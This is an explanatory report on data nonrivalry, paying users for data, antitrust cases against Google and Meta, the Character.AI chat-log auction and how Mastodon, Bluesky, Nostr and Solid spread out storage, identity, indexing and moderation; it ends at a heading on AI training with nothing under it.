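Data is what economists call nonrival, meaning that any number of firms can train on the same records at once. Software that a hospital trains to detect skin cancer on its own patients' images, for example, would do better with images from every hospital in the country. Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, argue that ownership therefore matters largely apart from fairness, because a firm that owns data may refuse to sell it to a buyer that could become a stronger competitor.

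In the simplest version of their model, a firm's output is

Y = D^η × L, with D = [αx + (1 − α)x̃N] × Y.

L is the firm's labour, D is the data it can learn from, and N is the number of firms, all the same size. The firm may use a fraction x of the data from its own customers and a fraction x̃ of the data from other firms' customers, and α is the weight on its own data. The exponent η measures how much data matters. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.06, so that returns to data diminish steeply, and set α at 0.5.

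They then add privacy costs and the risk that selling data helps a competitor replace the firm, and compare four arrangements. Welfare here combines consumption and privacy. A score of 92.5% means people are as well off as they would be under the best arrangement if they consumed 7.5% less.

| Arrangement | Share of its own customers' data a firm uses | Share of other firms' data it can use | Welfare compared with the best |
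|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal planner | 56% | 56% | 100% |
| Consumers own the data | 49% | 49% | 99.5% |
| Firms own the data | 100% | 13% | 92.5% |
| Law bans sales of data | 100% | 0% | 39.6% |

*Consumers should own their data*, by Jones and Tonetti, concludes that consumer ownership of data generally works better than firm ownership. Firms that own data use all of it themselves, which is more than their customers would like, and sell little. Consumers who own data hold some back for privacy but sell the rest to anyone who will pay. Consumer ownership remains better under a wide range of assumptions about privacy and competition, and where firm ownership is better, the difference is less than 1%.

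Jones and Tonetti say their numbers for the size of these gains are illustrations, not a formal calibration. The large effect they find for a ban on sharing depends on an extreme assumption, that about 100,000 firms each find every other firm's data equally useful. Their formula then implies that sharing 49% of all data roughly doubles a firm's output compared with a ban, but with ten firms, which is more like a single industry, the same sharing adds about 11%. Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Is data nonrivalrous?* similarly objects that the model does not hold if firms can learn only from their own customers. For example, Tesla might have built its systems so differently from its rivals' that their driving data was useless to it.

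Firms in this model know that each purchase creates data the customer can sell, so they charge more. With the example's numbers, prices rise by about 4.8%, which cancels out the income from the data, so consumers also don't get richer at the firms' expense. A search engine that had to pay for clicks might similarly show more adverts or charge for searches. People in the model gain because firms learn from more data and become more productive.

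Jones and Tonetti want people to own their data so that it is shared more widely. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that people already own their data and find that too much of it is shared. The two models leave out different things. In Jones and Tonetti's model, consumers weigh their own loss of privacy, but sharing their data does not expose anyone else, and firms never use data to charge some people more. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, the platform gains a fixed amount per unit of information, with no extra benefit when many firms learn from the same records. Wide sharing therefore looks better for skin images, which help many hospitals and reveal little about strangers, than for records that predict who can be talked into gambling.

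### Why individual shares come out small

Platforms' profits limit how much they could pay users. Facebook made an operating profit of about $20 billion in 2017. Shared equally among its roughly two billion monthly users, that would have been about $10 each. Reddit's licences with AI developers come to about $1 a year for each of the 73 million people who used the site daily in late 2023.

An equal split ignores the fact that some people's data is more useful than others'. The usual proposal for measuring each person's contribution is the Shapley value. If contributors join one at a time, each person's share is the value they add when they join, averaged over every possible order. The shares always add up to the total value.

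In the example, one person's data is worth 90.5 to the platform, because it reveals everything about that person (worth 50) and 81% as much about the other (40.5). Both people's data together is worth 100. If Ana arrives first, she adds 90.5 and Ben adds 9.5. If Ben arrives first, the amounts are reversed. Averaging the two orders gives each a Shapley value of 50, much more than the 19 and 3.8 that the market paid, because a market pays people roughly as if each had arrived last.

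But the platform contributes too, since the data in this example is worth nothing without its software and computers. If the platform counts as a third contributor, it gets 0 if it arrives first, 90.5 if it arrives second and 100 if it arrives last, for an average of 63.5. Ana and Ben get 18.25 each. The share that the Shapley value gives users therefore depends on who counts as a contributor, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

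Diminishing returns increase the platform's share. If the value of a service rises with the number of users to the power a, the platform's Shapley share with many similar users is about 1/(1 + a). If the value doubles whenever the number of users does, a is 1 and the platform gets half. If a is 0.5, it gets two thirds. If a is 0.06, the figure Jones and Tonetti use for the importance of data, it would get 94%, and the users, perhaps a billion of them, would split the remaining 6%. Someone with rare data, such as scans of an unusual disease, could earn much more, because their data would add something however many users had already joined.

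Calculating exact shares is impossible at this scale. Thirty contributors can form more than a billion groups, and valuing a group's data may mean training a model on it. Companies would have to estimate the shares from samples, and users would have to trust the estimates. The method also rewards fake accounts. Suppose Ana and Ben hold identical records worth 100, so each gets 50. If Ana copies hers into a second account, each of the three accounts gets a third, and she collects two thirds of the money.

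Shapley values also leave out what a person loses by disclosing data, because they measure only what the data is worth to the buyer. Ana's 50 is well above 19, but she valued her privacy at 100, so she would still rather not have sold her data.

### Attempts to pay people

Some companies have long paid for data. Nielsen, the audience research firm, rewards people who let it record what they browse and buy. Its panels are small, however, so each member's data represents many other people. Firms that tried to buy ordinary people's data in bulk have found it harder. Datacoup, a New York start-up, offered about $8 a month in 2014 for access to card transactions and social media accounts, and has since closed.

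Blockchain developers have built markets that aim to work without a company in the middle. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes eleven markets for data or AI models. On Ocean, the owner of a dataset issues tokens that give access to it, and either fixes a price or lets the price move automatically with demand. Buyers can also run their program on the owner's machine, so the records never leave it.

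Vana is closer to a union. Its members export their records from services such as Reddit and Spotify into shared pools, which sell access to AI developers. The pools process the data inside protected hardware. Buyers get access by destroying some of Vana's tokens and some of the pool's, and 80% of the fees go to contributors. Vana also gives new tokens to the highest-ranked pools, and updates the rankings every three weeks. This subsidy makes earnings hard to interpret, because a member who receives new tokens may not have supplied anything a customer wanted.

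Other projects pay for something more like ordinary work. Hivemapper sells street maps made from drivers' dashboard camera images, and pays drivers more for images that are recent, unusual or in demand. Grass pays people to share their idle internet connections, uses the connections to copy public web pages, and sells the copied data for training AI. The people who wrote the pages get nothing from the sale, so Grass is a poor example of paying for user data.

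There are few reliable figures for how much members of these markets have earned from actual buyers. Allen and colleagues conclude that the benefits of decentralisation remain unclear, except for payments. Several of the markets set prices centrally, and others let sellers choose, as ordinary data markets do. Allen and colleagues see more promise in tools that let buyers check data without seeing it. Without such tools, a buyer has to look at a dataset to judge it, but even a sample gives away part of what is for sale, and anyone who buys the whole set can copy and resell it.

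Sharing out the revenue of the whole data trade would not pay users much either. Allen and colleagues cite a market research estimate that data brokers had sales of more than $270 billion in 2024. If the brokers kept nothing, that would come to about $50 for each of the world's roughly 5.5 billion internet users. The part based on personal data is smaller, because much of the trade concerns businesses.

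A data cooperative is owned by its members, who pool their data and decide together who may use it. Some cooperatives don't pay members for their data. Midata, a Swiss cooperative for health data founded in 2015, lets members choose which research projects can use their records but does not pay them. This avoids tempting people who need money to give up sensitive records, and it means that it doesn't matter how much each member's share would be worth. The approach suits medicine better than advertising, because people may be glad to help researchers.

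Data unions are meant to bargain with the platforms directly. Campaigners founded one in the Netherlands, De Datavakbond, in 2018. A union's main threat is a data strike, in which members stop using a service or block it from recording them. Li and colleagues also discuss feeding a platform false data and giving good data to its competitors. All of these tactics need a great many people to take part. Jonker says a union would also need legal support, because a platform could otherwise keep using members' old data and the models already trained on it.

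Diminishing returns weaken a data strike too. If the value of data is proportional to its quantity raised to the power 0.06, a platform that lost half of its users' data would lose only about 4% of that value, and one that lost nine tenths would lose about 13%. A strike would be much more effective if users stopped visiting the site, since half as many visitors see roughly half as many adverts. Users' attention probably gives them more bargaining power than their data does, but to use that power they have to give up the service, and the median US Facebook user wanted $38 to do that for a month.

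## What economic and social harms follow, and how well are they shown?

Most web platforms are free to users, so the clearest economic harms fall on others, such as businesses that advertise on a platform or sell through it. A US court found after a full trial that Google overcharged advertisers. The evidence for most other alleged harms is weaker, and several have causes other than user data.

### Advertising prices

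In August 2024 Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that Google had unlawfully maintained monopolies in general search and in search text ads, the short written adverts beside search results. The case centred on contracts that made Google the default search engine in Apple's and Mozilla's browsers and on Android phones. Mehta also found that Google had charged "supracompetitive prices" for the adverts, higher than competition would have allowed, according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*.

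Advertisers bid for these adverts in auctions whose rules Google sets. Suppose a florist would pay up to $4 for a click and the next bidder would pay $2. In a simple auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, the florist pays $2. If Google sets a minimum price of $3, the florist pays $3, which is still less than the $4 it was willing to pay. If one click in five leads to an order, the extra dollar per click adds $5 to the cost of each order, and customers may pay some of that. A rival search engine with as many users would limit how high Google could set the minimum price, because the florist could advertise there instead.

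Rising prices alone would not prove an overcharge, because each click is worth more to the advertiser if Google gets better at matching adverts to searches. The court had to compare actual prices with those in a hypothetical competitive market, and its finding is not an estimate of the size of the overcharge.

Google is appealing, arguing that it won the market "fair and square" and that Apple and Mozilla chose it because it gave their users the best experience and because the deals would earn them the most advertising revenue. Mozilla made Yahoo the default in Firefox in 2014 but later returned to Google, and Google says this was because users wanted it. In *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*, Mulholland (2026) gives the company's view that people use Google because they want to. Allcott and colleagues found that most people would still choose Google if they knew how good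 Bing was, which partly supports this view.

The point about revenue helps Google less, because a search engine that earns more from each advert can pay a browser maker more to be the default. A rival with equally good results could therefore still lose the contract. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the US government asked the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding and overturn Mehta's decision to let Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reported that both sides wanted a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026.

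Mehta accepted that the contracts kept rivals from getting the searches they needed to improve. But Allcott and colleagues estimate that Google's data would hardly help Bing win users, so default settings and a real preference for Google probably explain more of its power over advertisers than user data does. Data can even make advertising cheaper, since advertisers on Meta's platforms faced higher costs when they lost access to some of it.

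### Entry and investment

The next alleged harm is that large platforms discourage investors from backing companies that might have replaced them. This is hard to prove, because nobody can count the companies that never started.

In 2018 Berners-Lee predicted that the next 20 years would be much less innovative than the last. Eight years later, that looks doubtful given the rise of OpenAI and Anthropic. Mulholland cites competition from "well-funded start-ups" as a reason to doubt the verdict against Google. But OpenAI and Anthropic built a new kind of product, largely with money from existing platforms, so their success is weaker evidence that someone could finance an ordinary search engine slightly better than Google.

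Platforms can also buy possible rivals. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition authority, sued Meta over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. A judge ruled against the FTC in November 2025, finding that it had not shown that Meta still had a monopoly, given competition from TikTok and YouTube. The FTC has appealed. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposes the appeal, according to Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law*. Nobody can now test whether Instagram would have grown into a serious competitor to Facebook or stayed small without Facebook's money and engineers.

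TikTok shows that a newcomer can win a huge audience from companies with far more user data. But its large Chinese parent company paid for its growth, so its success is weak evidence that a small start-up could do the same.

The platforms' huge spending on data centres is a problem for Prüfer and Schottmüller's prediction that a firm nearly stops innovating once it has won its market. Much of this spending followed the success of ChatGPT, so the platforms may be investing because they fear competition again. That would fit the wider claim that competition encourages innovation, but it would also mean that their large collections of user data had not made them feel safe.

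### Publishers and sellers who depend on one company

A news site that sells advertising space usually needs an ad server, software that chooses an advert for each space on the page. It may also offer the space on an ad exchange, where advertisers bid while the page loads. Google runs both an ad server and an ad exchange. In *United States of America, et al. v. Google LLC*, the government accused Google of monopolising three advertising technology markets and illegally tying its products together.

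In April 2025 a federal judge in Virginia agreed about two of the markets, publishers' ad servers and ad exchanges. In practice, publishers had to use Google's ad server to get live bids from its exchange, which made it hard to switch suppliers. This harm came mainly from Google owning two linked services and selling them together. Even an ad server with excellent data could have lacked live access to the exchange.

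The judge nevertheless decided against breaking up the business. US agencies have now failed in all three of their attempts to break up large technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. Gannett, the Daily Mail and a large group of website owners are also seeking redress, and want a trial in New York to go ahead while Google appeals against the government's victory, according to Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*.

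User data may matter more for shops that sell through a marketplace. In *Data Sharing and Market Power with Two-Sided Platforms*, Kirpalani and Philippon model a marketplace that learns shoppers' tastes and sells this information to merchants. Shoppers more easily find products they like, which benefits everyone at first. But the platform also gains bargaining power over merchants, because it can sell copies of successful products under its own label and because merchants have fewer customers elsewhere when more shoppers find what they want on the platform.

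Suppose each pair of boots sold through a marketplace creates $30 of gain for the merchant and platform to divide. The merchant could earn $10 by selling elsewhere, and the platform would earn nothing without this merchant. If each receives what it could earn without the other and they split the remaining $20 equally, the merchant gets $20 and the platform $10. Better data then raises the gain to $34, but the platform could now earn $10 from its own copy of the boots, and the merchant could earn only $4 elsewhere. The same method of splitting gives the merchant $14 and the platform $20. A merchant who had to recover $16 a pair in start-up costs would have opened before the change but not after it.

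With fewer merchants, shoppers have less choice and can end up worse off despite the better matching. Each shopper ignores this effect when sharing data, so shoppers as a group share too much. Kirpalani and Philippon's model explains why online marketplaces may need more regulation than physical shops, but it does not measure how many merchants have stayed away. Whether the loss of merchants outweighs the improvement in matching could differ from one marketplace to another.

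### Privacy

A company of any size reduces people's privacy when it records something they would rather keep to themselves. Concentration makes this worse by bringing records together. One company might know that a woman searched for a medicine, another that she drove to a hospital, and a third that she cancelled a week of meetings. A company that runs her search engine, maps and calendar can connect all three. Privacy International argues that personal data becomes more valuable as companies combine more of it, which encourages them to collect as much as they can.

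It also argues that people cannot really refuse because there is no equivalent service. This is partly true. People can switch to a more private search service, as Cliqz's users did, but they may get worse answers to rare queries. People who leave a social network may lose touch with friends.

The companies' own privacy policies show how much they collect. The harm is harder to measure because it includes discomfort and caution as well as lost money, and the low prices people accept for their data don't reflect it well. Concentration may not be the main cause of that harm. Data brokers trade personal records without running a popular service, and a hundred small companies can together collect as much as one large one. Regulators can also supervise a few big companies more easily than many small ones. Ireland's data protection authority negotiated with Meta over AI training, but it could hardly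 do the same with thousands of small firms.

Google says forcing it to share search data with competitors would put Americans' privacy at risk. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but each additional company holding the data would need to protect it.

### Many people's records in one place

Records can also outlive the company that promised to protect them. Former Google researchers founded Character.AI in 2021 to let people chat with AI characters, some of which posed as therapists or doctors. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and planned to auction its platform, including users' chat histories. The histories covered more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). Some chats were about suicidal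 thoughts or eating disorders. Each chat was linked to the user's profile and internet address, and sometimes to the company's risk score for that user.

In November, 42 attorneys general from both main US parties asked the court to reject the proposed terms. Character.AI had told users it would not sell their personal information. Under the terms, the buyer could have ignored the company's privacy policies, refused users' requests to delete chats, and resold the data. The court also ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale of user data, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

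Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company that was one day old, to open the bidding. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer, the New York investment firm Octave Advisors, secret until the judge insisted on disclosure. The first offer was $10 million.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.ai denies that it is selling to "a data buyer". It says the new owner will keep the service running and that user data will move with the platform so people can keep their accounts and chats, but that under-18s' accounts and data will not be transferred. The court still has to approve the sale, and a hearing is scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

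Excluding minors deals with one of the most serious objections, although the exclusion may miss teenagers who gave a false age. The announcement also promises high privacy standards but mentions no ban on selling the data later. The $32 million also covers the brand, apps and AI models, but even if all of it were for the US accounts, it would come to about $1.50 per account. Someone might pay a great deal to keep their chats with a pretend therapist private, even if those chats are worth almost nothing to a buyer.

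Nobody has shown that a buyer misused these chats, so the case is evidence of a risk more than of actual harm. It also fits poorly with criticism of the largest platforms, because Character.AI was much smaller than Google or Meta, and small companies are more likely to go bankrupt.

A similar trade-off applies to theft. Splitting records among smaller companies makes a huge breach less likely, but it can expose more people on average if those companies have weaker security. Suppose one company holds records on 100 million people and has a 1% chance each year of losing them all to hackers. On average, that exposes a million people a year. If 100 companies each hold records on a million people and each face a 3% chance, the average rises to 3 million. But the single company could expose all 100 million people at once, which would almost never happen with the 100 companies unless they shared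 a weakness, such as the same faulty software.

### Control over what people see and say

Social media was the preferred news source of 18% of Americans in 2024, up six percentage points from 2023, according to *Islands of Algorithmic Integrity* (2025). A platform's staff write the rules about what people may post, and its algorithms determine which posts most people see. A post ranked very low may stay online but reach almost nobody.

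Arun (2026), in *Restricting Platform Creep*, describes how this power can spread. Arun uses "platform creep" for the gradual growth of the largest platforms' cultural and political power, which has three features:

- Platforms gain more control over how people communicate and form groups, by making greater use of algorithms and AI. For example, AI now does some of the moderation that people used to do.
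- Major social media and AI companies influence the institutions that produce and spread knowledge, including the press and universities.
- Platforms influence the law and the public debate about how to regulate them.

Arun argues that a regulator who deals with only one of these will probably fail. Competition law can limit a company's power without ending harmful practices that are common across the industry. Rules for platforms can restrict those practices without reducing the companies' political influence or strengthening the weakened press.

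This is a useful account of how different kinds of power might support each other, but it does not separate their effects. A newspaper may be weaker because a platform took its advertising, because its readers preferred other entertainment, or for both reasons. Arun also describes extreme competition within the industry to hold people's attention. If that competition causes much of the harm, adding similar companies could make it worse.

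Critics disagree about what platforms are doing wrong. Conservative critics in the US want to take away nearly all of the platforms' editorial power, while progressives want more moderation, according to *Social Media as the New Gatekeepers*. Platforms that depend on advertising have a reason to allow most speech, since more posts attract more people, but also a reason to remove posts that would drive away users or advertisers. Neither reason depends on a platform favouring one political party.

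Monteiro (2026), in *Platform Federalism*, thinks both of the usual solutions fail because neither changes who is in charge. Requiring neutrality would stop platforms from moderating in ways that help users speak, such as removing sellers of fake cures from a forum for cancer patients. Requiring better procedures and public reports would leave decisions with the platform's owner. Monteiro wants users to have power collectively, and notes that Congress made user control US policy in Section 230, the law that shields online services from most liability for what their users post.

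The power to rank posts or ban people comes from owning the service. User data makes ranking more precise, but a company could delete its users' viewing records and still decide whose posts appear first. Experiments that change people's feeds for a few weeks can measure some effects on what they read and believe. The largest claims about public opinion concern effects like those of changing everyone's feed for ten years, which are much harder to measure.

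### Political influence

Platforms could affect politics by helping campaigns reach particular voters. Privacy International says that platforms offer user profiles to political parties as well as to advertisers. A detailed profile may reveal which voters are worried about crime or rent. But predicting how people will vote is easier than changing how they vote, and a precisely targeted message can still be unconvincing.

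The companies could also influence laws about themselves, as Arun argues. They can pay for lobbying and research, and politicians need access to their audiences. This influence has limits, since US agencies have sued Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple. The agencies have not broken up any of them, but observers quoted by Law360 point to legal and practical difficulties, so this is weak evidence of political capture. Nobody has a good estimate of how different technology law would be if the companies were smaller. Their influence on law probably depends more on their money and audiences than on their user data, so giving others a copy of the data would leave most of that influence in place.

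### What users gain from concentration

Some of this concentration also improves services, because pooled records make search results and spam filters better and help catch fraud. If a thief uses a stolen card once at each of 40 shops within an hour, each shop sees one ordinary purchase, but a company that processes payments for all of them sees all 40 and can block the card.

Large companies can also spread the cost of security over more people. A security team that costs $15 million a year works out to 15 cents per user for a service with 100 million users, but $150 for one with 100,000. A small service can hire a specialist firm, but that firm then becomes another concentration of many people's records.

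Users also get most of these services free, and seem to value them at far more than the companies earn from them. The losses that Allcott and colleagues estimated from defaults and mistaken beliefs about Bing are small by comparison. The benefits don't justify overcharging advertisers or selling private chats, and some of them might remain under different ownership. But a remedy that made search noticeably worse for everyone could easily harm users more than it helped them.

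### Which harms would remain if others had the data?

The table shows how strong the evidence is for each harm, and what would probably happen to that harm if competitors received copies of the platforms' user data but the same companies still owned the platforms.

| Alleged harm | Strength of the evidence | Main cause | Effect of spreading the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| People use a search engine they would not choose if well informed | Measured, at about $6 per user a year | Defaults and mistaken beliefs | Almost none |
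| Search adverts cost too much | Found by a court, size unknown, under appeal | Google's market share and default contracts | Small |
| Publishers depend on Google's advertising tools | Found by a court, under appeal | Tied products | Small |
| Merchants lose bargaining power | Inferred from a model | Data, access to shoppers and copying | Could help if rival marketplaces grew |
| Fewer companies enter and invest | Inferred, with mixed evidence | Money, habit, takeovers and sometimes data | Could help small search engines most |
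| People lose privacy | Collection documented, most of the harm inferred | Collecting and combining records | Could make it worse |
| A sale or theft exposes private records | Risk documented in the Character.AI case | One company's control of many records | More places to leak from |
| Platforms shape public opinion | Control documented, long-term effects largely conjecture | Ownership of rules and ranking | Small |
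| Platforms shape the laws that govern them | Attempts plausible, size of the effect conjecture | Money and audiences | Small |

Spreading data would therefore most help competitors that have too little of it. Addressing worries about bans, biased ranking or political power requires changing who controls the service. The effect on privacy depends heavily on whether spreading data means giving more companies a copy of someone's records or moving the only copy to a place that person controls.

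## How do decentralised web services work, and what do they spread out?

When someone posts a photo on Instagram, Meta stores it, confirms who posted it, makes it findable, decides whose screens it appears on and may train AI on it. Decentralised services divide this work among several operators, but each design divides it differently. Any online service has to handle the first four of these functions, and somebody may want to do the fifth:

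- storage, which means keeping posts and other records
- identity, which covers an account's name and the proof of who controls it
- the index, a catalogue that lets people find posts, replies and followers across the whole service
- ranking and moderation, which determine what people see, in what order, and what they don't see
- training, or using the records to build models

A company can gain a great deal of power by controlling just one function. If it runs the only index, for example, it can make a post invisible to nearly everyone, even though the post is still on its author's own computer.

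### A post on Mastodon

Mastodon's servers exchange messages through ActivityPub, a protocol that the web's standards body, the W3C, adopted in January 2018. The specification, *ActivityPub* (Lemmer-Webber, Tallon and colleagues, 2018), gives every account an outbox for what it sends and an inbox for what it receives.

Suppose Maya has an account on a small server for cyclists and posts advice on mending a puncture. Her app puts the post in her outbox. Her server then looks up her followers' inboxes and sends the post to them. Tom follows her from a server in another country, so his server receives a copy, and his app shows it to him. If Maya has 10,000 followers on 300 servers, her server can send one copy to each server's shared inbox instead of sending 10,000 copies.

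There is no central index, and each server has only the posts that have reached it. If Tom replies, his server notifies Maya's, but other servers with copies of her post may never receive the reply. People on different servers can therefore see different conversations under the same post. Kleppmann, Frazee and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bluesky and the AT Protocol* that forwarding everything to every server would fix this, but each server would then need a copy of the whole network, making small servers expensive to run. Most of them work for Bluesky, a competitor, but ActivityPub's own specification describes much the same problem under the name "ghost replies".

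Anyone can read Maya's public posts without logging in. She can restrict a post to her followers, but the people who run her followers' servers have full access to everything stored there, including that post. If she deletes a post, her server sends the other servers a request to delete their copies, but the protocol can't enforce it.

The administrator of Maya's server can hide her account from everyone there except her followers, or suspend it, in which case the server erases her data after 30 days. An administrator elsewhere can hide or suspend only their own server's copy of her account, according to Mastodon's moderation guide. They can also block Maya's whole server, which cuts off all of its users. Ordinary users can hide a server's posts from themselves but can't fully block it, according to Fedi.Tips' *Blocking and Muting Servers on Mastodon*. By default, people on a blocked server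 can still view public posts on the server that blocked them.

If Maya moves to another server, her followers move with her automatically, provided their software supports it. She can carry over the lists of people she follows and has blocked as files. Her posts stay behind, her username changes, and she can't move again for 30 days, according to Mastodon's guide to moving accounts. She has to start the move from her old account, so if her server shuts down overnight, she loses her followers too. This is a real risk because the people who run servers have to pay for them, and some are volunteers.

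### The same post on Bluesky

Bluesky's developers wanted people to be able to ignore servers altogether. They built the service on the AT Protocol, which Kleppmann and colleagues compare to the web and its search engines. Many small servers store the posts, as websites store pages, and a few large services gather and index them. If Maya and Tom both use Bluesky, her post reaches him like this:

1. Maya's app sends the post to her personal data server. The server adds it to her repository, which holds all her posts, likes and follows.
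2. The server computes a short fingerprint of the whole repository and signs it with Maya's key. Changing any post would change the fingerprint, so others can check that the post is hers and that nobody has altered it.
3. A relay collects the post, along with new records from all the other data servers it knows, and passes them on in a single public stream called the firehose.
4. An application view reads the firehose, counts likes, puts replies in order and works out which posts belong in Tom's timeline.
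5. Tom's app asks his data server for the timeline, and his data server gets it from the application view.

Anyone can also run a feed generator or a labeler. A feed generator selects posts by a rule, such as "popular posts about cycling", and returns a list. A labeler attaches judgements, such as "spam", to posts or accounts. Users choose their feeds and labelers, and the application view applies the labels by hiding posts or adding warnings, as *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) describes.

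Maya's name on Bluesky is a web domain, and she can use one she owns, as The New York Times does with @nytimes.com. The name points to a permanent identifier, and a public document for that identifier lists her current name, data server and key. To move, she copies her repository to a new data server and updates the document. She keeps her name, posts and followers, which is much better than what Mastodon offers.

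However, each new version of the document must be signed with a key listed in the previous version, and Maya's data server normally holds that key so that she can log in with a password. If the server disappeared or its operator refused to help, she would need her own key and a recent backup, and most people presumably have neither. The documents are also kept in a central directory, according to AT Protocol's *The Authenticated Transfer Protocol*. Whoever runs the directory can't forge a new version without Maya's key, but could stop providing the latest one.

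Almost everything on Bluesky is public, including likes, follows and blocks. Blocks are public because every application view needs the list of who has blocked whom to enforce them. Mutes are private. In 2024, direct messages went through a central service run by the company, and the AT Protocol overview leaves private content to "an entire second phase" of development.

A data server can suspend Maya, a relay can leave out her posts, and an application view can hide them from everyone who uses it. The application view probably matters most, since most people read Bluesky through the one the company runs. If the company censored her unfairly, somebody else could index the same data and show her posts again. For *Seeing the Politics of Decentralized Social Media Protocols*, Oshinowo, Hwang and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten developers and experts. One of them, a Bluesky engineer, hoped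 that if the company went bad, "someone else could start another one". The Blacksky and Eurosky projects are already working on this kind of backup, according to *The Astrosky Ecosystem* (2026).

A data server for a few people can run on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card. In July 2024, when Bluesky had 6 million users, keeping a live copy of every repository cost $153 a month, excluding the computing needed to turn the copy into timelines and search results. Bluesky's *Federation Architecture* predicts "a few large full-network providers" and many smaller ones. For now, Bluesky, which has raised venture capital, pays for most of the shared services.

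### The same post on Nostr

On Nostr, Maya's app generates a pair of keys in place of a conventional account. She signs posts with the private key, and the public key identifies her. Under *NIP-01*, Nostr's basic specification, her post becomes an "event" containing the text, the time, her public key and her signature. Her app sends the event to several relays. These are simple storage servers, unlike Bluesky's relays, which gather posts from the whole network.

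Tom's app sends a filter to the relays he uses, such as "posts by this public key since Monday". Each relay returns the matching events it has, then sends new ones as they arrive. Relays don't have to communicate with each other, so Tom sees Maya's post only if they share at least one relay. Some services index the whole network, but people don't rely on them to communicate. Kleppmann and colleagues quote Nostr's creator as writing that "to use Nostr one must embrace the inherent chaos".

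Anyone who can connect to a relay that holds Maya's post can read it. A relay can refuse her posts, and the specification includes a sample message telling a user that they are banned. She can still use the same key to post to other relays, so no single operator can take away her identity. But if she loses her private key, nobody can restore her account, and anyone who copies the key can post as her.

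Switching relays is easy because Maya's signature is valid on any of them. She can copy her old posts to a new relay, as long as she or some relay still has them. Relay operators decide which posts to accept and how long to store them. Some relays are free and others charge, according to Very Good Ventures' *What is Nostr?*.

### A data request in Solid

Berners-Lee's Solid project deals more with personal records than with public conversation. Suppose Maya keeps a log of her bicycle rides in her pod, a personal data store, and wants a route-planning app to use the log.

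Maya first chooses a company to host her pod, or hosts it herself. Schill (2020), in *Solid specs and implemenations report*, found two major providers, both of which also handled logins. When Maya opens the app, her login provider confirms who she is and gives the app an access token, which works like a temporary pass. The app shows this token to the pod's server and asks for the ride log. According to *Solid-OIDC*, the specification for this step, the server doesn't need an existing relationship with the login provider.

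The server then checks the ride log's permissions, which list who may read the file, who may change it and who may change the permissions. They identify each person or program by a web address called a WebID. If the permissions allow it, the server sends the log. The app can save a suggested route in the pod, and a different app can use that route later without approval from the first app's maker. Akamai's *An Overview of the Solid Data Protocol* describes this separation of apps from data as central to the design.

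So Maya decides who can read her rides, although the pod's host can presumably read them too unless she encrypts them. If she withdraws the app's permission, the app can't fetch anything new, but its maker may have kept a copy of what it already read. Her host or login provider could also lock her out. To change hosts, she has to copy her files to the new one. If her WebID is an address on the old host's website, she may also need a new WebID, and other people would then have to update the permissions they gave her. Whoever hosts the pod pays for the storage and can pass the cost on to her.

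Solid has no shared index. To find the most popular cycling route in a city, an app would need permission to read thousands of pods. This protects privacy but makes it harder to build services that depend on everyone's data, such as traffic forecasts.

### Which kinds of concentration each design could reduce

| Function | Mastodon (ActivityPub) | Bluesky (AT Protocol) | Nostr | Solid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
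| Storage | The user's server, with copies on followers' servers | A data server the user chooses, with copies in relays and application views | Several relays the user chooses | A pod the user chooses |
| Identity | A name tied to one server | A portable name, with a central directory and keys usually held by the data server | A key held by the user | A web address and a login provider |
| Index | Each server covers what it has received | A few large indexes, mostly run by one company | Each relay covers what it stores | None shared |
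| Ranking and moderation | Server administrators, plus users' own blocks | Separate feeds and labelers, enforced by application views | Relays and apps | Each app |
| Training | Anyone can collect public posts, server by server | Anyone can collect public posts from one stream | Anyone can collect posts from open relays | Those with permission to read |

Mastodon most clearly spreads out moderation. No one can set the rules for the whole network, and a country, a university or a cycling club can run a server under its own rules. But each administrator controls storage, identity and moderation for everyone on that server. The administrator of a very large server would therefore have much of a platform's power over its users, although users who left could still talk to people on other servers.

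Bluesky's design separates these powers, so Maya could keep her data server if she disliked the company's moderation, or keep the moderation and change servers. This should make it easier to leave. The index is still the weak point, because running one for the whole network costs more than most hobbyists would pay, and few people have a reason to switch while the company's index works well. Kleppmann and colleagues think the network can be healthy with a small number of indexes as long as people can change between them. That seems right if the alternatives already exist when something goes wrong, but less so if someone has to build one in a hurry.

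Nostr does the most to stop anyone from deleting a person's identity, but it gives up password resets and reliable delivery, which many people would miss. Solid could stop a company from being the only holder of someone's records. But if most people chose the same two or three pod hosts, those hosts would hold a great many private files, with the same risks of theft or sale as before.

None of this spreads out records of searches and clicks, like those Cliqz learned from. On Bluesky, Maya's likes are public, but her repository doesn't include her searches or the posts she read without liking. The operator of the application view receives the requests from her data server and could learn from them. A rival with a full copy of the public data would still lack those records, so a data feedback loop could start again at the application view. Likes may be a good enough substitute for those records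 in ranking posts, but they would be a poor one in search.

### Open posts and AI training

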